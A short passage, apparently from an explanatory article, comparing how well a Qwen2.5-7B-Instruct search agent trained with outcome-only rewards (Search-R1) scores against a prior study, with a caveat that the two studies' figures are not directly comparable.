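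The 2026 study suggests that the outcome-only agent could have done much better. With the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model and 9,000 questions, Search-R1 scored 39.6% or 45.2%, depending on the command format. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the teams used different collections and test samples. But with a complete collection and a suitable command format, a few thousand questions were enough to train a competitive agent without rewarding individual steps.
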